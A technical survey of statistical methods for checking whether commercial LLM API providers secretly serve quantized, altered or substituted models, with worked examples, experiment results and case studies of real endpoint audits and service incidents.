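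When the two sources are the same, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. Gao and colleagues use the *Hamming kernel*, which counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token.

In the weather example, two replies from the reference model share their first word with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 and their second with probability 0.71² + 0.29² = 0.588, so they match at 1.168 positions on average. The substitute uses each word half the time, so two of its replies match at one position on average, as do one of its replies and one from the reference model. The MMD is therefore 1.168 + 1 − 2 × 1 = 0.168.

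The squared differences in word frequencies add up to the same number, with 2 × 0.20² from the first word and 2 × 0.21² from the second. In general, the MMD with the Hamming kernel is the sum, over all positions and tokens, of the squared difference between the two sources' token frequencies.

The test has four steps:

1. Collect N replies from each source, choosing prompts at random from a fixed list.
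2. Estimate the three averages from all pairs of replies, without pairing any reply with itself.
3. Find out how large the MMD gets by chance, either by repeatedly drawing both sets from the reference model or with a permutation test on the collected replies.
4. Flag the service if at most 5% of these chance values are as large as the observed one.

In the weather example, with 100 replies from each source, the estimate for an honest service has a standard deviation of about 0.017. The substitute's value of 0.168 is almost ten times that.

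### Why the number of possible texts drops out

For an honest service, the standard deviation of the estimate is roughly 2.8·s/N, where s measures how much the similarity score varies between pairs of replies. If the score is the share of matching positions, s cannot exceed 1, so the error shrinks as 1/N whether there are four possible texts or 10¹³⁰.

Even with a bounded error, the number of samples needed can grow as √k. Suppose the kernel gives 1 for identical texts and 0 for all others, which makes this the collision test again. The error is still bounded, but the MMD is now the sum of (P(x) − Q(x))² over whole texts. If a TV distance of ε is spread evenly over k equally likely texts, this sum is only 4ε²/k. Since s is about 1/√k, the difference is detectable only when N is of order √k/ε².

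The Hamming kernel avoids this because it does not divide a difference in a token's frequency among all the texts that contain the token. If "very" becomes less common as the first word, every reply provides evidence of the change, however it continues. The calculation is nearly the same as in the test for product distributions.

Like that test, the Hamming test cannot distinguish two sources with the same token frequencies at every position, because their MMD is exactly zero. In the weather example, it cannot detect the source that chooses its two words independently, although that source's TV from the reference is 0.126. The test can miss much larger differences in longer texts. A source that picked each of 50 tokens independently, using the reference model's frequencies for that position, would write nonsense. Its TV from the reference would be close to 1, but the Hamming test could not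 detect it with any number of samples. Conversely, adding one word to the start of every reply can produce a large MMD.

No provider would sell nonsense, so the practical question is whether realistic substitutions change token frequencies.

### Compressed, watermarked and replaced models

Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 short excerpts from Wikipedia in five languages, at temperature 1 and with at most 50 tokens per reply. They used each model in 32-bit precision as the reference and compared it with 16-bit, 8-bit, 4-bit and watermarked versions. Unlike the undetectable schemes, this watermark changes the model's probabilities by raising the scores of some tokens. Each test used 250 replies from each source, or about 10 per prompt. They repeated the experiment with ten sets of prompts.

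The median power was 77.4% but varied widely between models, as the table shows. The false-alarm rate was between 4% and 7%.

| Model | Power against watermark | Power against 4-bit | Power against 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% |
| Llama-3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% |
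| OLMo 7B | 47% | 99% | 36% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 75% | 63% | 24% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% |

The reported median power covers only the Llama and Mistral models. For these models, the test's average power was about 96% against 4-bit versions, 77% against watermarks and 63% against 8-bit versions. The median appears to be the middle one of these three numbers, leaving out the 16-bit versions, which the test detected much less often. For 8-bit Gemma-2 and 8-bit Llama-3.1 8B, the test did hardly better than flagging 5% of cases at random.

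Other kernels did much worse. On Llama-3 8B, a kernel that counts only identical texts as similar flagged 4% to 5% of the altered versions. A kernel based on *edit distance*, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, flagged 14% to 16%. It defines similarity as the exponential of minus the edit distance, so two texts ten edits apart have a similarity of only 0.00005, and in practice only near-identical texts count. Identical replies are more common for short coding problems, and there the identical-text kernel detected the 4-bit version 77% of the time.

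The 16-bit results need more caution. Tests that count identical replies eventually reached full power against the 16-bit versions, while the Hamming test improved slowly. Gao and colleagues suggest that the two formats differ in ways the Hamming kernel hardly captures. But the way they reused stored replies could produce this result by itself. They drew every sample with replacement from a pool of stored replies, with 15,000 per prompt for the 32-bit model and 5,000 for each other version. With 100 draws for each of 25 prompts, redrawing the same stored reply creates about 8 identical pairs within the 32-bit sample, 25 within the 16-bit sample and none between the two. When both samples come from the 32-bit pool, it creates about 17 identical pairs between them. A test that counts repeats would detect this difference even if the two formats had identical distributions. Such repeats are rare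 at 10 draws per prompt, so they don't affect the headline result.

Gao and colleagues compared replies from different models character by character, because different models split text into different tokens. When a model from another family completely replaced the reference model, the test's power was 100% for every pair. Power was lower within the Llama family. It was 53% when Llama-3.1 8B replaced the 70B model, which is the substitution a buyer would worry about, and 75% when the 70B model replaced the 8B one. The paper's text gives the 75% figure for this pair.

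Comparing characters also makes smaller changes harder to detect, though more samples can compensate. The power to detect the 8-bit version of Llama-3 8B fell from 79% with tokens to 30% with characters. Using 50 replies per prompt instead of 10 raised it to 96%. Allowing for honest variation reduces power further. For their audits, Gao and colleagues accepted a service if its replies fit either the 32-bit or the 16-bit model, and lowered the false-alarm rate to 1%. The power to detect a watermark on Llama-3.1 8B was 62% with tokens and 32% with characters, and it dropped to zero under these rules.

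The test is also sensitive to changes that a buyer might consider legitimate. It detected a temperature of 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1 at least 97% of the time in the three models tested, so a provider that runs the right model but ignores the requested temperature would fail. It also detected further training of Llama-3 8B with power above 50% after 42 small training steps, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

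### Substituting only some of the replies

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, applied the Hamming test to a provider that mixes replies from the advertised model and its 8-bit version. For smaller models, the test's power stayed below 20% even when every reply came from the 8-bit version. It detected complete substitution well for larger models, but its power fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate, when only 20% of replies came from the 8-bit version.

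This drop follows from the definition of the MMD, which adds up the squared differences in token frequency. Replacing a fraction ρ of replies multiplies each difference by ρ, so the MMD is multiplied by ρ². At ρ = 0.2, it is 4% of its value under complete substitution. Since the error shrinks as 1/N, a buyer needs 1/ρ² times as many replies, or 25 times as many here. If detecting complete substitution took 250 replies, detecting this partial substitution would take about 6,250.

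These findings mostly agree with the original experiments. Gao and colleagues report a power of 8% for one small model in 8-bit precision, and they tested only complete substitution. Their 77.4% fairly describes how often about 250 replies are enough to detect a provider who always uses an altered model, averaged over a particular set of alterations. It is little guide to how often they would detect a provider who uses one occasionally.

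### Ranking each reply against local ones

The Hamming test makes no use of the reference model's probabilities, although a buyer with the weights can compute them. *Rank-based uniformity testing*, proposed in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, does use them, and needs only one paid reply per prompt:

1. Send each of 100 ordinary user prompts to the service once, and generate 100 replies to each prompt locally.
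2. Give every reply a score that measures how typical it is of the reference model.
3. For each prompt, find the share of local replies that score lower than the service's reply, breaking ties at random.
4. Check whether the 100 shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the service runs the reference model, its reply is one more draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to have any rank among the local replies. This is true for every prompt, so the tester can combine results from very different prompts.

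The score is the average *log-rank*. At each position, the reference model ranks all tokens from most to least likely, and the tester takes the logarithm of the rank of the token in the reply. A reply made up entirely of top-ranked tokens ("very warm" in the weather example) scores 0. A reply with one second-ranked word scores 0.35, and a reply with two scores 0.69. After "quite", the two words are equally likely, so "warm" can count as first. The reference model produces the three scores with probabilities 0.56, 0.29 and 0.15, and the substitute with probabilities 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30. Only 30% of the substitute's replies therefore land in the lowest 56% of the range.

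The *Cramér–von Mises statistic* measures how uneven the shares are. With the N shares sorted as r₁ ≤ … ≤ r_N, it is

ω² = 1/(12N) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2N) − rᵢ)².

When the shares are evenly spread, it averages about 0.17 and exceeds 0.46 only 5% of the time. With 100 replies from the substitute in the weather example, it averages about 2.8.

Each reply contributes a single number, so the number of prompts needed again does not depend on how many texts are possible. The paper supports this with a calculation for single tokens that follow Zipf's law, under which a token's probability falls as a power of its rank. If a provider's change shifts the exponent by a small amount ε, the number of prompts needed grows as 1/ε², whatever the vocabulary size.

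The researchers chose log-rank from five candidate scores, including the log-likelihood and the average rank, because it best separated models from their altered versions. They chose it using the same models and prompt collection as in the main experiments, so the results may be slightly optimistic.

The researchers measured performance under partial substitution by varying the share of altered replies from 0 to 100% and averaging the power over this range. A test with no power below some share and full power above it would have an average power of one minus that share. A test that raises alarms at random 5% of the time scores 0.05.

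| Altered model | Rank-based test | Hamming test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Mistral or Gemma with a hidden jailbreak prompt | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

A jailbreak prompt, which makes a model ignore its safety rules, changes the replies so much that the rank-based test can detect it in roughly one request in ten. The test also did best at telling apart five unrelated or differently sized models, and it detected LoRA training on 500 examples after one pass through the data. No test reliably detected the 8-bit versions.

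The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Hamming test. Both tests had 100 paid replies, but the Hamming test used them on 10 prompts, although Gao and colleagues had found that more prompts increase its power. It also had 100 local replies, compared with 10,000 for the rank-based test. Comparing the rank-based test with a third method is more informative, because that method used the same replies and log-rank scores but compared the scores of all prompts together. Its average power against the 4-bit Gemma was 0.02, compared with 0.39 for the rank-based test. Scores vary so much from prompt to prompt that this variation hides the effect of the model, and ranking each reply among replies to the same prompt removes it.

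Combining prompts can hide a substitute whose replies are unusually typical for some prompts and unusually atypical for others, because the two effects can cancel and leave the shares evenly spread. The test also cannot detect a source that only changes the relative frequency of replies with equal scores. A provider who knew the method could have the genuine model answer the prompts likely to give unusual scores. The paper does not test this case.

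Hardware differences pushed the tests' false alarm rates above the intended 5%. When the researchers ran identical models on two types of GPU, the rank-based test reported a difference in 6% to 9% of trials and the Hamming test in 8% to 14%, which at the upper end is nearly three times the intended rate. The paper counts all of these results as agreement because it treats only a rate above 50% as a real difference.

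### Prompts on the border between two answers

A buyer without the model's weights can check whether a service has changed since an earlier date. Chauvin and colleagues do this with *border inputs*, prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are nearly tied. At a temperature close to zero, a tiny change to the model can stop one of the two tokens from appearing.

They derive this from a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) for small changes to a model's parameters:

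SNR² = hᵀJᵀΣJh / T².

Here h is the direction of the change, J describes how the token scores respond to it, T is the temperature and Σ is the covariance matrix of the sampled token. The numerator is the variance of the changes in score, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. The number of samples that the best possible test needs is proportional to 1/SNR². If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities p and 1 − p, the formula becomes

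SNR² = p(1 − p)·d²/T²,

where d is the change in the difference between their scores.

Lowering the temperature reduces the denominator but usually reduces p(1 − p) even faster. If the two scores differ by a gap g, p(1 − p) shrinks like exp(−g/T), so the SNR falls to zero. The exception is an exact tie, where p(1 − p) stays at ¼ and the SNR grows without limit.

Suppose two tokens have tied scores, and a change to the model moves the scores 0.01 apart. At temperature 1, the probability of the higher-scoring token rises from 0.50 to 0.5025, and detecting this with both error rates at 5% takes about 430,000 samples. At temperature 0.01, the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.73, and 45 samples are enough. If the scores started 0.1 apart, lowering the temperature to 0.01 would not help, because the less likely token would appear less than once in 20,000 replies before the change, and detection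 would take more than 100,000 samples.

Exact ties between real numbers should almost never occur, but computers round scores to a few digits and server noise changes them slightly. Chauvin and colleagues tried 20,000 very short prompts on each of nine models, three times each at temperature zero, and kept those that gave more than one answer as border inputs. They found between 105 and 1,182 per model, or about one for every 50 to 570 requests. There is no random sampling at temperature zero, so the differences must come from server noise. How often each answer appears can therefore depend on how busy the server is, as well as on the model. The researchers mixed in simulated traffic to allow for this.

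The tester picks five border inputs and collects 50 first tokens for each as a reference. At each later check, the tester collects three more first tokens per input, calculates the total variation distance between the old and new token frequencies, and averages it over the five inputs. A high average indicates a change.

The theoretical part of the paper analyzes a stricter rule, which reports a change whenever a token appears in one set but not in the other. That rule would be unusable with only three new samples per prompt. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, one of them is missing from three samples 25% of the time, so a check of five such prompts would give a false alarm 76% of the time. The average TV works better because it is about 0.25 for an unchanged model on these prompts and 0.5 for a model that now gives only one of the two answers to each prompt. An unchanged model reaches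 0.5 in only about one in 1,000 checks.

On the TinyChange benchmark of slightly altered models, border inputs reached an AUROC of 0.90, close to that of log-probability tracking, at a cost of $2.20 for a year of hourly checks. The Hamming test, which Chauvin and colleagues also adapted to temperature zero, reached only 0.61 at the same cost. Its best result was 0.88 at $67 a year, which is the basis for the claim that border inputs cost one thirtieth as much as other text-only methods. Border inputs still reached 0.87 when the model had been altered by only a single training step on one example.

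This sensitivity applies to small changes that affect every request. TinyChange includes neither lower precision nor partial substitution. If a provider sends 10% of requests to a model that always gives one of the two tied answers, that answer's frequency rises only from 50% to 55%. Detecting the difference takes about 1,100 samples, compared with the 15 in each check. A provider could also recognize such prompts and handle them differently. Because the method compares a service with its own past, it cannot detect that a provider has used the wrong model from the start.

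### Favorite numbers and colors

Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, identifies models by their answers to questions such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100". Models favor certain answers, and these differ from model to model. In 30 attempts in English, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47. The entropy of the answers was typically about one bit, so answers repeat often enough for a tester to compare their frequencies directly.

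Bruckner asked 165 models ten such questions in four languages and measured the distance between answer frequencies with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. The false alarm and miss rates were both 7.3% at the threshold where they are equal. With eight combinations of question and language, or about 120 requests, both rates were 10.6%.

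A real audit would probably have higher rates than these. The honest comparisons were between two halves of the same model's answers, collected at the same time and through the same mix of providers. When the reference came from a different provider, the AUROC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. Bruckner also collected the answers through OpenRouter rather than running the models, so he had no independent proof of which model produced them. The impostors were other models on the list, which are much easier to recognize than an 8-bit copy of the right model.

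### The case for trusted hardware

Cai and colleagues concluded that no text-based method was reliable against a determined provider. Besides the Hamming test, they trained classifiers to recognize a model from its writing. Mingjie Sun and colleagues had used the same approach to tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and to tell larger models from smaller ones in the same family with about 80% accuracy. When Cai and colleagues tried to tell models from their 8-bit versions, accuracy was between 48% and 52%, no better than chance.

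Benchmark scores also did little to distinguish a model from a substitute. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama-3 70B answered 78.2% of questions correctly and its 8-bit version answered 77.8%. A provider could also recognize questions from a well-known benchmark and send them to the genuine model. Asking a model for its name works unless the provider adds a hidden instruction to give a different one. Models correctly answered fewer than 5% of direct questions about their size or precision.

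The later tests answer some of these objections. Rank-based testing sends ordinary prompts only once each, which makes an audit harder to recognize, and border inputs make frequent checks cheap. Some of the failures also reflect small samples, since the Hamming test detected the 8-bit Llama-3 8B when given five times as many replies. But none of these experiments shows that a text-only test can detect occasional use of an 8-bit model with a few hundred requests, so the pessimism of Cai and colleagues still looks justified for that kind of cheating.

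The proposed alternative is a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a processor that can produce a signed statement of which program and model weights it is running. The provider's operators cannot change the program or weights unnoticed. In a trial with Llama-3 8B on one Nvidia H100 GPU, the protection reduced total output for 64 simultaneous requests by about 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second, and output for a single request by 15%.

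This takes far less computation than cryptographic proof, and it does not depend on how much the substitute's text differs from the original model's. As with the proofs produced inside an Intel processor, the buyer has to trust the hardware and the provider has to cooperate. Someone also has to publish a verifiable fingerprint of the correct weights and serving software.

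## Audits of commercial model services

Outsiders who test a commercial service rarely know which model wrote its replies. Anthropic provided an exception in 2025 when it published an account of three faults that had changed some replies from its Claude models.

### A partial fault at Anthropic

The first fault began on August 5, when Anthropic's routing system started sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming version that could read much longer inputs (*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, McAllister, 2025). On August 29, a routine change in load balancing sent many more requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool,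 had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

Two more faults appeared in late August. One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English replies. The other came from a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip, and sometimes removed the most likely token from the candidates before one was sampled.

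Anthropic's own checks did not catch the routing fault for weeks. According to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company opened an investigation only in early September. In the log, Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped isolate the faults. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its evaluations missed the decline "in part because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read, and the complaints did not point to a single cause because each fault had different symptoms on different hardware.

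The routing fault amounted to an unintended partial substitution, with ρ at about 0.008 for more than three weeks and 0.16 at its peak. A tester who could recognize every misrouted reply would have needed 574 requests in early August, and 27 at the peak, for a 99% chance of seeing one. Misrouted replies were probably much harder to recognize than this assumes. A tester who could detect only a shift in an average would have needed about 400 times as many requests in early August as at the peak (derived below).

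The routing was also "sticky", so later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first. Sending 574 messages in one conversation would therefore have revealed little more than sending one. An auditor would have learned more by starting many new conversations and comparing Anthropic's service with Amazon Bedrock, which sells access to the same model. An equivalence test can make this comparison without access to Claude's weights. The fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock, so the two services differed when the fault was at its peak.

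### Eleven of 31 Llama endpoints

Open-weight models are easier to audit because the developer's weights provide a reference. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the Hamming test, which compares the tokens or characters at each position, to 31 endpoints serving four versions of Meta's Llama at nine companies. (An endpoint is one model as served by one provider.) Eleven of the endpoints differed from the weights Meta had released.

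| Provider | Endpoints tested | Endpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure, Deepinfra and Together | 12 | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

Chance cannot explain this result. The test had at most a 1% risk of a false alarm on each endpoint, so 31 exact copies of the reference would produce at most about 0.3 alarms on average. Each set of prompts cost less than $1, even on the most expensive endpoint.

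The choice of prompts affected the verdicts. Three of the 11 endpoints passed when they continued Wikipedia excerpts and failed only on coding or chat prompts. Gao and colleagues used those extra prompts only for the two 8B models, so the larger models had fewer chances to fail.

A failed test does not show what the provider changed. By the test's own measure, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The published examples suggest that Perplexity may have used a lower temperature than the requested 1, rather than a different model. Asked to continue a passage about a book of interviews, Perplexity's endpoint named the same publisher and year in all three replies shown, while the reference model's three replies varied. A lower temperature would produce this pattern even with the right weights.

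A pass does not show that the model is unchanged. Together had disclosed that it quantized its models, and all four of its endpoints passed. Percy Liang, one of the paper's three authors, co-founded Together. The paper declares this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

Later audits have used other tests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* covers five models on three large commercial services. The rank-based test mostly agreed with the Hamming test and a second comparison method, and it was less sensitive to small mismatches in decoding settings than tests that compare strings. This agreement is some evidence that the results were calculated correctly, but two tests can also agree because both detect the same harmless difference.

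Chauvin and colleagues checked 131 endpoints for changes over time using border inputs, which are prompts with two nearly tied answers. In the earlier example, an unchanged model crossed the threshold in about one check in 1,000. At that rate, hourly checks of 131 endpoints would produce about three false alarms a day.

### Unofficial resellers

The evidence of outright fraud is stronger for unofficial resellers. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) summarize several measurements from that year. In one, *Real Money, Fake Models*, about 45.8% of the unofficial endpoints examined failed a check of the model's identity. One endpoint sold as OpenAI's GPT-5 had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Another project, GateScope, recorded unannounced downgrades, switches between models and billing discrepancies at services that resell access to many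 models.

Changing the temperature or system prompt is unlikely to make GPT-5 resemble a particular 9-billion-parameter model, so the GLM-4-9B match is hard to explain without substitution. The 45.8% failure rate is weaker evidence of substitution, since a fingerprint check can also fail when a reseller adds its own instructions. Neither result applies to established hosting companies, which have different incentives from anonymous resellers.

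### Why an honest service can differ

Anthropic's products are a second example of the right model giving different replies. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before answering. On March 26, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. On April 16, it added an instruction to keep final replies under about 100 words unless the task needed more, and one evaluation later showed that this instruction lowered performance by 3%.

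Anthropic reports that none of this affected its API. A test comparing Claude Code's replies from February and April could have correctly found a difference even though the company had not substituted a cheaper model. Users still had reason to complain, so a difference can matter to buyers even when it isn't the kind of fraud they suspect.

A composite null hypothesis separates these questions by listing the versions of a model that a provider may honestly serve. Gao and colleagues listed only two, Llama's weights at 32-bit and at 16-bit precision, and flagged an endpoint only if it failed the tests against both. An endpoint that used 16-bit weights would fail the test against those weights at most 1% of the time, so it would fail both tests at most 1% of the time.

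The same argument works for a list of any length, as long as the provider's actual settings are on it. But every added entry reduces the test's power, and the loss can be severe when the list includes several temperatures.

### API-TAIL's use of outliers

TokenRhythm's API-TAIL (October 2026) avoids part of this problem because changes in settings and partial substitution leave different patterns in a batch of replies. A change in temperature makes all the replies slightly more or less probable under the reference model, while partial substitution leaves most replies unaffected and makes a few stand out. The test needs only the returned text, but the tester must have the reference model's weights.

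1. **Measure the surprise.** The tester runs each reply through the reference model. A token with probability q has a surprise of −log q. At each position, the model's own probabilities also give the average surprise H and its variance σ². The reply's score is its total excess surprise in units of standard deviation:

z = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²),

where sₜ is the surprise of the token at position t.

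2. **Fit one temperature.** The tester recomputes the scores at temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01, and keeps the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch add up to nearly zero.
3. **Count the outliers.** At that temperature, the tester counts the replies with z above 3.
4. **Compare with honest settings.** Before the audit, the tester generates replies locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and runs the first three steps on them. For each configuration, the tester finds the count that honest batches exceed at most 5% of the time. The largest of these counts is the threshold, and the tester flags a service whose count is higher.

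Suppose the reference model chooses at each of 100 positions between a likely token with probability 0.9 and an unlikely one with probability 0.1. Its replies contain 10 unlikely tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 3, so z is the number of unlikely tokens minus 10, divided by 3. A reply with 20 or more unlikely tokens is an outlier, and about 1 in 500 replies that do come from the reference model will be one.

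Suppose an honest provider uses a temperature of 1.27, which raises the probability of the unlikely token to 0.15. If the tester still assumed a temperature of 1, about a tenth of the provider's replies would be outliers. Once the tester fits the temperature, the expected number of unlikely tokens in a reply is 15, and a reply is an outlier if it has at least 26, so a substitute model's reply with 30 is still an outlier.

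Fitting the temperature does not account for every setting an honest provider might use. Some providers penalize tokens that have already appeared, which makes particular replies surprising in a way that no temperature reproduces. The list of configurations therefore includes several such penalties, along with different truncation rules, a default system prompt and weights stored at lower precision. The resulting thresholds are between 5 and 8 outliers in 200 replies, although a normal distribution would produce fewer than one on average.

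### API-TAIL on live endpoints

*API-TAIL* tests the method on services for Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma-4-31B-it, all reached through OpenRouter. In one set of requests, the researchers asked for at most 30 tokens at a temperature of 0.5. In another, they left the sampling settings to the provider and allowed up to 400 tokens.

They classed 26 endpoints as honest and simulated 4,000 audits of each by drawing batches of 200 from its collected replies. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. Including penalty configurations made a large difference for the endpoint run by Qwen, the model's developer. Without them, API-TAIL flagged that endpoint in 27% of the audits with short replies.

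The providers were judged "honest" based on their documentation and a brief check that they followed the requested temperature. Nobody verified which weights they ran. If one of the 26 occasionally used another model, its low alarm rate would mean that the test failed to detect the substitution.

For the power estimates, the researchers knew the true substitution rate because they built the mixtures themselves, combining live replies from a substitute with replies they generated locally from the advertised model. The table shows how often API-TAIL detected a 10% substitution rate using 200 requests.

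| Advertised model | Substitute | Short replies | Long replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
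| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

These results are strong given that only about 20 of the 200 replies come from the substitute. With a threshold of 7, eight outliers among the replies are enough to trigger a flag. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in requests and used two to eight minutes of time on one graphics processor.

The important exception is Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the advertised model. When the developer served it and the replies were long, the test's power never rose above 0.07, even with 400 requests, a quarter of them answered by the substitute. The test detected the same model from another provider 69% of the time. If both services ran Qwen3.6-27B, the difference must come from how they served it. Some of the power in the table may reflect the substitute's serving settings, and a dishonest provider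 who chose those settings carefully could be much harder to catch.

API-TAIL also accepts much of what a buyer might call cheating on quality. Its list of honest configurations includes weights compressed to 4 bits, and live 4-bit endpoints for Qwen passed almost every audit. With long replies, it flagged 4-bit endpoints for Gemma in 2% to 53% of audits, but several of those endpoints also ignored the requested temperature or added a system prompt. It flagged one endpoint in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. That endpoint's provider openly documents its own system prompt, but the prompt was not on the list.

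*API-TAIL* reports that two earlier methods, the Hamming test and the rank-based test, had zero power at 10% substitution. This comparison needs care because its authors work for the company that developed the new method, and they had adapted both earlier tests. They calibrated both against the same list of configurations, which neither test was designed to handle. They also gave the Hamming test two replies per prompt in the main comparison, whereas Gao and colleagues had used about ten. A separate check on Qwen with ten replies per prompt also gave zero power, even at 25% substitution.

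The cause is probably the missing temperature fit. When the researchers removed that step from API-TAIL, its power also fell to zero in three of the four combinations of model and reply length. Without the fit, one threshold must cover every honest temperature, which makes it too high for almost any test. The experiment shows that simply giving the rival tests a longer list of honest settings does not work, but it does not show how well they would work if each had its own temperature fit.

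### How the cost grows as substitution becomes rarer

Counting outliers has another advantage when a provider substitutes another model for only a small fraction ρ of replies. Suppose a share q of the substitute's replies contain a feature that the reference model never produces. As in the earlier calculation for audits with proofs, the probability that N independent requests all miss the substitution is (1 − ρq)^N, so the number of requests needed grows roughly as 1/ρ.

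Suppose instead that the substitute has no telltale feature and only shifts an average, such as the length of a reply. If its average differs from the reference model's by Δ, the service's overall average differs by only ρΔ. With a standard deviation of σ per reply, the average of N replies has a random error of σ/√N. To keep both error rates at 5%, the shift must be about 3.3 times this error, which gives

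N ≈ 10.8·σ² / (ρ²Δ²).

Halving ρ now quadruples the number of requests. The table compares a feature found in half of the substitute's replies with an average that the substitute shifts by one standard deviation. The miss rate is 5% in both columns.

| Share of requests substituted | Telltale feature | Shifted average |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 11 |
| 10% | 59 | 1,100 |
| 1% | 598 | 108,000 |

In practice, the reference model will occasionally produce almost any feature. If a is the share of its replies that contain the feature, honest replies contribute about aN occurrences, with random variation of about √(aN), while substitution adds about ρqN. As long as ρq is well above a, the number of requests needed grows roughly as 1/ρ. Once ρq falls below a, the tester has to detect a small increase over aN, and the number grows as 1/ρ² again. For a = 1% and q = 50%, this change happens at around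 ρ = 2%.

When a service sends a fraction ρ of its requests to a substitute model, its chi-squared divergence from the reference is exactly ρ² times the substitute's. If the substitute only makes ordinary replies somewhat more or less common, the substitute's divergence is moderate, and every test needs on the order of 1/ρ² requests, whatever statistic it uses. Telltale outputs make the substitute's divergence very large because their probability under the reference is close to zero, so a better statistic may then need fewer requests.

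API-TAIL's results fall between the two patterns. If the required number of requests grew exactly as 1/ρ, halving the substitution rate ρ and doubling the requests would leave the power unchanged. For Gemma-4-26B-A4B with short replies, power fell from 0.89 to 0.51 when substitution went from 10% of 200 requests to 5% of 400. When DeepSeek was substituted for Qwen, power fell only from 1.00 to 0.96 because DeepSeek's replies stand out more.

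Using a rare feature safely also takes many replies from the reference model. If a single occurrence triggers an alarm, the tester must know that a is at most 0.05/N to keep the total false-alarm rate over N requests at 5%. Seeing no occurrences in M reference replies shows only that a is probably below 3/M. The tester therefore needs about 60 reference replies for each request to the service, or about 3,500 for the 59 requests in the table. A tester who has the weights pays only for computing, but others may have to buy the replies from an official service.

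All of these calculations assume that the provider chooses a model independently for each request. Zhang and colleagues simulated sticky routing with 80 requests and 30% substitution. When the provider kept the same model for 16 requests at a time on average, the power of their test fell from 1.00 to 0.77. Their 95% intervals for the share of substituted replies were also too narrow, containing the true share only 35% of the time.

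### Identifying a model by its random strings

The simulated test, IRIS (July 2026), asks a model for random output and looks for patterns that help identify it. One prompt asks for 16 random zeros and ones, and another for eight random digits. Each model deviates from randomness in its own way, just as each picks certain numbers too often. The tester doesn't need the model's weights, but does need a trusted source of replies from the advertised model and from possible substitutes.

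The tester collects these replies and trains a classifier on features such as the frequency of each symbol and the length of repeated runs. The classifier's score estimates how unlikely a reply is to have come from the advertised model, and a reply that scores above a chosen cutoff counts as a tell. The tester uses the known replies to estimate the rates a and q from the previous calculation, then works out the smallest N that should reach the desired power and fixes it before querying the suspect service.

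After the N requests, the share f of tells also gives an estimate of the fraction substituted:

ρ ≈ (f − a)/(q − a).

If tells make up 5% of replies from the advertised model, 65% from the substitute and 23% from the service, the estimate is 30%.

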